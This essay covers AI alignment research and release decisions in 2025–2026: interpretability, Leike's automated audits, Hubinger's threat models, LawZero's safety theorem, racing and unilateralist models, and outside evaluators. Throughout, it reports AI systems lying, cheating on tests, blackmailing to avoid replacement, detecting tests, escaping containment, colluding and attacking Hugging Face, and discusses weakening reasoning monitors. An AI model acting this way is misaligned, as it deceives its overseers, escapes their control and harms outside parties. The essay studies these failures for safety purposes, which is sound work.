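
### Reading a model's internal workings

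When a model's behaviour might mislead them, researchers can look inside it. Leike thought in 2023 that interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but that it would be crazy not to try it. Researchers can change any value in a network and see what happens, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Leike told Filan that networks are still hard to interpret because each neuron helps to represent many concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons.

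Amodei was more hopeful. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His researchers had found a way to separate concepts that overlap inside a model, and had identified more than 30 million of them in one medium-sized model. They could also follow some of a model's reasoning. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which helped activate "Austin". In one exercise, a team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

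In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that they had dropped the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole models, and would use whatever methods helped with particular safety problems. They had tested the concept-separating method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, and a much simpler tool called a linear probe had done better. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, using weights that researchers have fitted to labelled examples.

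Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim the same month. He argued that a full understanding would help most when outward behaviour fits several explanations, as when a model might be scheming, and that it would be more likely to remain useful for future models. His team had made progress by training small models in which nearly all the connections were zero, so that people could trace the few that remained. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, the relevant part of the network was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

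The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as evidence of progress. Nanda's team wants evidence that methods work on today's problems, which protects it from spending years on an elegant but useless theory. But a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and researchers won't have examples of a kind of deception they have never caught. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives another reason for ambition, which is that a more capable model can get better at behaving well in tests without clearly getting better at hiding that it is thinking about the test.

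Amodei's deadline has not arrived, and when it does, it may be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met it. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell whether a tool detects most of them. Researchers could hide 20 flaws in a model and count how many the tool finds, though natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI and Dalrymple's new estimate

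In 2024 Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. ARIA, the British agency where Dalrymple works, put £59 million into his programme to develop the approach. The programme was to begin with areas such as electricity grids, where engineers can write down safety requirements, such as keeping the frequency close to 50 hertz.

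A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model and specification. Parnas made this objection to missile-defence software, and it gets stronger as the system's job gets broader. Bengio now makes the same point. He told 80,000 Hours that this approach needs a formula that equals 1 if harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, and that writing one is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. As of December 2026, nobody has such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

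In January 2026, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, he thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, and he hopes weaker, trusted AI systems can oversee stronger ones. His own programme doesn't seem to have caused the change.

It is surprising that evidence from current models could justify such a large change. Take the middle of each range, 45% and 6.5%. Suppose he simply ruled out the kinds of catastrophe that would have given clear warning by January 2026, and that none of the safe outcomes became less likely. The 55% chance of survival stays as it was, and the remaining danger, *x*, has to satisfy

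*x* / (*x* + 55) = 0.065

so *x* is about 3.8. He would therefore have to believe that more than nine-tenths of the original 45 points came from dangers that would already have shown themselves. Most of the researchers who worry about superintelligence expect the opposite, that the worst problems will appear only once systems are smarter than people. Dalrymple may have had other reasons, such as deciding that his first estimate was too high all along. But well-behaved models can't by themselves support so large a drop unless he expected badly behaved ones by now.

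### Leike's audits

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) makes the best argument for optimism about current models. Leike writes that he was nervous in early 2025 because developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests and, in staged scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about this that, he says, "didn't age well".

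He changed his mind largely because of automated audits. In each audit, one AI system gets a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another AI system then judges the record. On this measure, the Claude models that Anthropic released in September 2025 were much better aligned than those it released in May, and the November model was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the November model. Blackmail fell to almost zero after Anthropic trained its models on examples and exercises designed to reduce it.

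A model might do well in an audit only because it notices that it is being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data made a model much more likely to suspect it was being tested. After Anthropic removed that data, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, it should have behaved worse, so this is good evidence that the improvement was at least partly real. Passing blackmail tests is weaker evidence, because a model that has practised on similar exercises may pass without having learned anything general.

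Leike said he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. But he said that overseeing superhuman systems remained unsolved, and that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" (those requiring judgement, with no clear right answer) despite working on them for much of 2025. He hopes people won't have to align superintelligence themselves, and will need only an AI researcher that is as good as they are, that they trust, and whose work they can still read.

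He thought that system was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of models' behaviour. But when asked informally around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That implies the tools made their teams roughly 11–33% more productive, which was useful but far from a hundredfold gain.

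Leike suggested making up for the models' weaknesses by having them replicate their most interesting findings many times. This would catch random errors, but a reader of his post pointed out that it would miss the blind spots that copies of one model share.

### Hubinger's more cautious reading

Hubinger works at the same company and accepts much of the same evidence. In his post, published two months before Leike's, he wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned" and that he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over the average person's. But he thinks researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem, in which people can check what a model did and why.

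In early 2024 he had put probabilities on three ways in which training might lead to catastrophe. His post says how each had fared by late 2025:

| Possible cause | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | Looks unlikely; lowered to 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
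| Training on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, and still his greatest worry |

The last of these worries him most because an AI trained to run a business for years, for example, would do better if it gathered money and influence and avoided being switched off. If it also had goals of its own, it would have reason to behave well during training so that nobody would change them. Developers had not yet done much training of this kind, so their models' good behaviour was poor evidence of how models trained this way would behave.

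He also explains why misbehaviour may not stay easy to detect. Models learn to play characters, and a weak model that misbehaves tends to resemble a science fiction villain who makes threats and explains his plans. A more capable model can convincingly play a real superintelligence, which would hide its intentions better.

Hubinger calls Leike's plan to automate alignment research "a very good plan", but he doesn't want people to rely on it. Researchers may need to solve some of the hard problems just to make the automated researcher trustworthy. They also can't judge its work on problems they have never studied themselves, and a race between companies may leave it too little time. He and Leike disagree less about the evidence than about how far it generalizes. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* makes the sceptics' case more bluntly. It describes current models as basically trustworthy,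 but mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried.

### What the incidents of summer 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, developers' AI agents reached outside systems without permission. Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks.

Leike's results could still be right, since his audits covered models released by the end of 2025 and newer agents caused these incidents. But the incidents show that even a good audit provides limited assurance. If an audit of 3,000 scenarios finds no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 incidents over ten million tasks. Even that calculation assumes that the scenarios resemble the real tasks, and audits of one model in one conversation don't resemble thousands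 of agents working for days.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, said that alignment research had to extend beyond single conversations to systems with vast numbers of agents. It also said that perhaps the best news in AI safety was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor one another, and that there was reason to hope this would continue. Within months, agents were coordinating in ways nobody had intended. This doesn't prove that a monitoring model would side with the agents it watches, but it makes it much less safe to assume that it wouldn't.

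Optimists can reply that people found out about the incidents and survived them, as Garriga-Alonso expected when he argued that developers would get many chances to learn from failure. This is a fair point, but the number of undetected incidents is unknown, and an agent caught hiding its actions is evidence that others may try to do the same.

How worrying the incidents are depends on their cause. Bengio hypothesises that reinforcement learning produces systems that search for whatever earns a reward, and that they search better when they are larger and trained for longer. If so, this behaviour will get more serious as models improve, and stronger containment will only delay it. Casper and Mindermann think some recent incidents happened mainly because developers failed to apply established precautions. If that was the main cause overall, better engineering could prevent most such incidents.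 Both causes may have contributed.

### LawZero's safety theorem

In spring 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would be "astronomically unlikely" to achieve a difficult and harmful goal. LawZero published the theory behind the system that July and made a weaker claim in its press release, saying that the chance of training such a system into a dangerous one is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a more limited result.

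Their theorem concerns the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Training pushes it towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harm compared with saying nothing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor might put the chance at 55%, but also estimate a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system would refuse to answer.

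The system is dangerous if the Predictor underestimates harm often enough for the guardrail to allow a disaster. To avoid encouraging such underestimates, LawZero requires that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make himself right. If developers rewarded a Predictor for how its published forecasts turned out, it might also learn to make them come true, but a Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no reward for doing so.

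The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal reasoner. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the dangerous share of all the bands together is also at most C × R.

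If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is instead 100 million, the bound is 10%, which is too high to be reassuring. The system's safety therefore depends on R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue informally, but don't prove, that both should be small. They assume that C is finite and say that neither can be directly computed in practice.

Their argument about R is that a disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 important moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

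0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't rely on independence. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. A Predictor that incorrectly models how people come to rely on a chatbot could make the same mistake every time, and then the share might be close to 1%. The Eastport group's plan for missile defence had the same weakness.

The argument about C is that training is unlikely to select for dangerous Predictors, because it never rewards harm. This is plausible but needs evidence. Networks that predict anything well are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them easily because it rewards accuracy. If something that makes a Predictor accurate also tends to make it dangerous, training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

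The case for safety also requires the ideal reasoner to be safe behind the guardrail, which means that the data must contain enough information to recognise the danger and that many small, acceptable risks must not add up to a large one. Designers must also say which harms to prevent. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of one, and it only partly settles whether a network could hold beliefs that it can't or doesn't put into words. LawZero (2026) acknowledged most of these limits in its press release.

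Hubinger and his colleagues argued in 2023 that a network trained only to predict would remain a predictor rather than become an agent, and he thinks this has held up as models have grown. This offers some independent support for the idea behind Scientist AI, and it is better evidence than the theorem because it comes from real networks. But those networks predicted text, while LawZero wants its Predictor to judge whether statements are true, including statements about harms that nobody has seen.

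*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Bengio's method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents do. Other critics objected that an earlier version of the design would predict badly because it ignored its own influence on the world. The July paper addresses this objection by letting the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers without rewarding it for causing them. It has no comparable answer to the concern that Scientist AI will arrive too late.

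LawZero has published a theory but not yet a working system. Its paper contains no experiments. It lists what a method for separating facts from claims must achieve but doesn't supply the method. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early versions probably wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the products LawZero plans to demonstrate in 2027 may work well without testing the theorem.

Bengio and colleagues say how someone could prove them wrong. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those that are about equally accurate, and if they found many, R would not be small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

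### Whether confidence predicted results

These programmes can't show whether confident researchers are more likely to solve alignment, because nobody has solved it. The programmes also differed in money, people and method, so even if one succeeded, it would be hard to attribute that to its researchers' confidence.

The smaller forecasts had mixed results. Hubinger has so far been right about networks that only predict. The hope in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models would not collude looked too optimistic within months. In early 2025, Leike was too pessimistic about the next few models, but his 2023 timetable was somewhat optimistic. He had hoped to be nearly finished with an automated alignment researcher by mid-2026, and in January 2026 he could say only that one was in sight. A few forecasts that people happen to remember can't show whether optimists or pessimists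 are better calibrated.

Researchers' confidence more often followed their results than led to them. Leike became more hopeful after the audits improved, and Bengio after months of mathematical work, while MIRI and Google DeepMind's team lost confidence in methods that had given disappointing results. Responding to results this way is reasonable, but it makes the effect of belief on progress hard to isolate.

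Three of the forecasts have target dates in 2027: Amodei's goal for interpretability, the original Superalignment deadline in July, and LawZero's first demonstration. LawZero's will be the easiest to judge if it includes Bengio's planned comparison with ordinary models and if outsiders choose the questions.

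## When confidence decides whether to build or release

Most of those forecasts concerned research, where a mistake mainly wastes researchers' time and funders' money. A company that wrongly believes its system is safe can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Feynman made a similar distinction in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* disaster. He thought astronauts, like test pilots, should know the risks, and he admired their courage. But he objected to NASA encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

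### Trying and releasing

Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that an approach will produce a safe system. A year's work on it costs 0.05, and a safe system would be worth 1. If p is her chance of success, the work is worth doing when

p × 1 > 0.05

so any chance above 5% is enough. At 90%, she can expect to gain 0.85.

Now suppose a company has built the system and is 90% confident that it is safe. Releasing it gains 1 if the company is right but does 100 units of harm if the company is wrong. Release is worthwhile only when

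p × 1 > (1 − p) × 100

which requires a p of more than about 99%. At 90%, the company should expect a loss of 9.1.

Overconfidence also matters much more in the second decision. If the researcher's true chance is only 50%, trying is still worth 0.45, so her mistake does no harm. But if the company puts the chance at 99.5% when it is really 90%, it will release a system it should have held back.

Waiting has a downside too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. But a delay usually postpones the benefits, while some failures may be permanent. If a year of testing justified raising the company's confidence from 90% to 99.5%, release would then be worth about 0.5, more than enough to make up for 0.1 lost by waiting.

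Researchers can also endanger other people before they release anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The lenient rule suits ideas on paper and experiments with weak models, but researchers need something closer to the strict rule when they train or test a system that can break out of its test environment.

### One mistaken developer is enough

Releasing a system becomes more dangerous when several developers can each decide to do it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is true even if all the developers want what is best for everyone.

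Suppose releasing a certain system would do more harm than good, so that its true value is −1. Five developers estimate the value independently. Their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each developer releases the system if its estimate is positive. A single developer makes this mistake when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five makes it is

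1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

or 58%. With twenty developers it would be 97%. The developers need not be greedy or optimistic by temperament, because what happens depends on the highest of their estimates, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. He expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

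Developers could avoid most of these mistakes by agreeing to follow a majority vote. A mistake would then require at least three of the five to be wrong in the same direction, which would happen only 3% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be safer, but it would let one pessimist block a good system. If the system's true value were +1, a majority would approve it 97% of the time, but all five would approve it only 42%. The stricter rule makes sense when the harm from a bad release would far exceed the benefit from a good one.

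A developer that can't consult its rivals can require stronger evidence before it goes ahead. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions about how valuable such projects tend to be, each of four developers should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. If the project is really worth −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one developer goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

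These remedies work because the developers make different mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be wrong together, and voting would leave the chance of a bad release at 16%, the same as with one developer.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their proposal. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that America's military position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most people with access to the papers would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes like this may be easier to remember than failures.

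Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. An employee who reveals that an AI company has hidden a bad test result is acting alone, as Ellsberg did, but if she is wrong, the damage is probably limited and others can correct her. The case against acting alone is therefore much stronger for releasing a dangerous system than for warning people about one.

### Why races reward carelessness

Competition can lead developers to take too many risks even if they all judge the danger correctly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its system works without causing a disaster.

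Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.8, and another has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.4. Subtracting safety from capability gives the first team a score of −0.1 and the second a score of 0.2. The second team wins despite being less capable, and its lower safety level leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

How much safety the teams give up depends partly on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each of the *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

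If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, including for two versions in which teams know more.

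| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and greater enmity between them both raise the risk. Knowing more about capabilities also raises it, because a team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to cut corners. The percentages are not forecasts, since the model has only one winner and no laws, and nobody in it learns from earlier failures.

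A company's faith in its own approach can increase its enmity toward its rivals. Bengio writes that each American company claims it alone will deploy the technology morally. A company that believes this will see a rival's success as close to a disaster, so in the model it will take more risks to win.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

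In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Amodei's recruiting story is plausible evidence that companies copy one another's practices, but it doesn't show that such copying makes up for the faster race.

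### How a good record can lower standards

NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman found very little support for the managers' figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

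The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before *Challenger* exploded, but this record was weak evidence for the managers' estimate that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was almost 100%, but it was still 79% if the risk was 1 in 100.

Those flights had also shown warning signs. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

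Standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. NASA originally seems to have required two test engines to run without failure for twice as long as the operating time it would approve. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, even though a crack had already appeared by that point. It also argued that a cracked blade counted as a failure only if it broke. Feynman thought the launch schedule encouraged these changes, because engineers often couldn't work fast enough to meet the original standards.

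A company with a planned release date could do the same with an AI system. Each time a model misbehaved without serious consequences, people could take this as proof that the behaviour was tolerable and let the next model behave slightly worse.

### Whether developers will be able to learn from failure

Some researchers think developers can make AI safe by releasing systems, finding faults and fixing them. Leike told Transformer that safeguards can improve "incrementally with our models". Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models with deliberate flaws, to practise finding and fixing misalignment before it causes harm. Yudkowsky doubts there is enough time for this work before much more capable systems arrive.

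A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose developers build ten generations of models, and each generation has a 20% chance of a serious failure. In the first generation, one serious failure in 1,000 would be permanent. That share doubles each generation, reaching about half in the tenth. The chance of a permanent failure is 0.6% over the first five generations, but 19% over all ten. After the fifth generation, people would probably have seen and repaired at least one serious failure, and they could easily conclude that serious AI failures can be repaired.

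If developers learned enough from each generation to halve the chance of a serious failure in the next, their progress would exactly offset the rising stakes, and the risk over all ten generations would be only 0.2%. So Garriga-Alonso's confidence that people can survive AI failures is reasonable if safety improves about as fast as the damage from a failure grows.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than the previous model, but that alignment may not improve enough to stay ahead of the models' growing intelligence. He also points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other things OpenAI had taught them. Training had corrected one kind of misbehaviour without giving them a general respect for limits.

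Developers also have to notice a failure before they can fix it. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. It tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. But Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

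AI is also speeding up AI research, which leaves less time for repairs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, developers have about half as long to study each model before the next one arrives. This weakens one of Garriga-Alonso's reasons for optimism, that models improve slowly.

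Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could probably recover from that, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing. His forecast could be wrong, but the optimists' record can't show that, because it comes from before such systems existed.

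### What the companies did in 2026

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused the training of its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards.

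A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Pachocki had praised the alignment of GPT-6 Astra about three weeks earlier, so success with one model was a poor guide to the next.

These decisions show that a company can stop when its confidence falls, even if stopping is expensive. But OpenAI had the test results and made the decision itself. According to a headline in Transformer, scrapping the model was a good decision, but OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it. Outsiders also can't tell how often companies see similar results and release a model anyway.

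Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Using them to learn about later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

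Optimism about finding a safe design can be a reason to go slower, because the more researchers expect to learn in an extra year, the more a year's delay is worth. Someone who thinks nobody will ever find a safe design would expect little benefit from a delay unless people used it to stop development altogether.

In November Anthropic delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic stopped before a failure of its own forced it to, though it already knew about the failure at OpenAI.

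One reason Amodei gives for continuing to build AI is that he believes it can be made safe. He also says that the benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz can't find any explanation of why Amodei believes safe AI is possible, or of why he expects to find out if he is wrong.

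The objection is fair, because the possibility of a safe design is a reason to look for one but doesn't show that the next model will be safe. A promise to stop also means little unless the company says what evidence would make it stop. The January delay has somewhat clearer terms. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough, though Anthropic will decide what counts as enough.

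Anthropic is also testing a shorter delay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In the racing model, a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but it loses much less if they must wait too. This could explain why a company would ask for a stricter rule than it follows.

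Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only safe response is to stop the car. He first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

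Häggström imagines that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Waits of 14 days per generation would add only 84 days in total, while the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add about 12 to 18 months. But longer waits help only if researchers can see the danger before they reach it.

### Letting someone else judge

Pachocki thinks companies should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows, and he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back progress. The rule is sensible, but it gives a company another motive to feel confident. Kunda's experiments suggest that the people who most want the next model will find the evidence for its safety most convincing. Bénabou's model suggests that their colleagues may not correct them.

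One solution is to let researchers stay hopeful while somebody else decides whether to build or release the system. The developer would write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and outsiders would look for flaws in it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar idea from Amodei, in which a model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use.

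NASA had a good example of this separation. Feynman found that the shuttle's software was much better run than its rockets, because an independent group checked the programmers' work and took an adversarial attitude towards it. The group had found only about six errors, and NASA treated each one as very serious. Feynman saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere. But when checking works well, it can look like a waste of money, and managers had already suggested cutting back the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

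In the earlier example, a developer wrongly approves a system worth −1 in 16% of cases. If an outside evaluator is equally fallible but makes independent mistakes, both approve it in only 2.5% of cases. But they also both approve a system worth +1 in only 71% of cases, compared with 84% for the developer alone. If the evaluator relies on the developer's tests, the two may make the same mistakes, and the second opinion then adds little.

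The protection also disappears if companies can choose their evaluator. If a company can ask five such evaluators and needs only one to approve, it will get a bad system approved 58% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with evaluators in place of developers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this "evaluator shopping", and requiring that they have no financial ties to the company they evaluate.

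Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show can learn little more than the public can. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules but tells readers little.

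Evaluators also need the power to block a model. Amodei's legislative proposals would let authorities block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. As of December 2026, these are only proposals, and a company can still overrule the evaluators it invites in.

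Evaluators may also encourage risk-taking by publishing what they learn about capabilities. In the racing model, teams take more risks when they learn how capable everyone is. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of improvement helps the public understand the danger, but rivals also learn from it how fast they need to go. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing their safety findings and giving details of capabilities only to regulators, though safety and capability findings are often hard to separate.

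Even an independent evaluator with full access can't yet test whether a superhuman system is safe, so an honest one would often have to say that nobody knows. In that case, the developer can't go ahead if it must show that the system is safe, but can release the system if the evaluator must show that it is dangerous.
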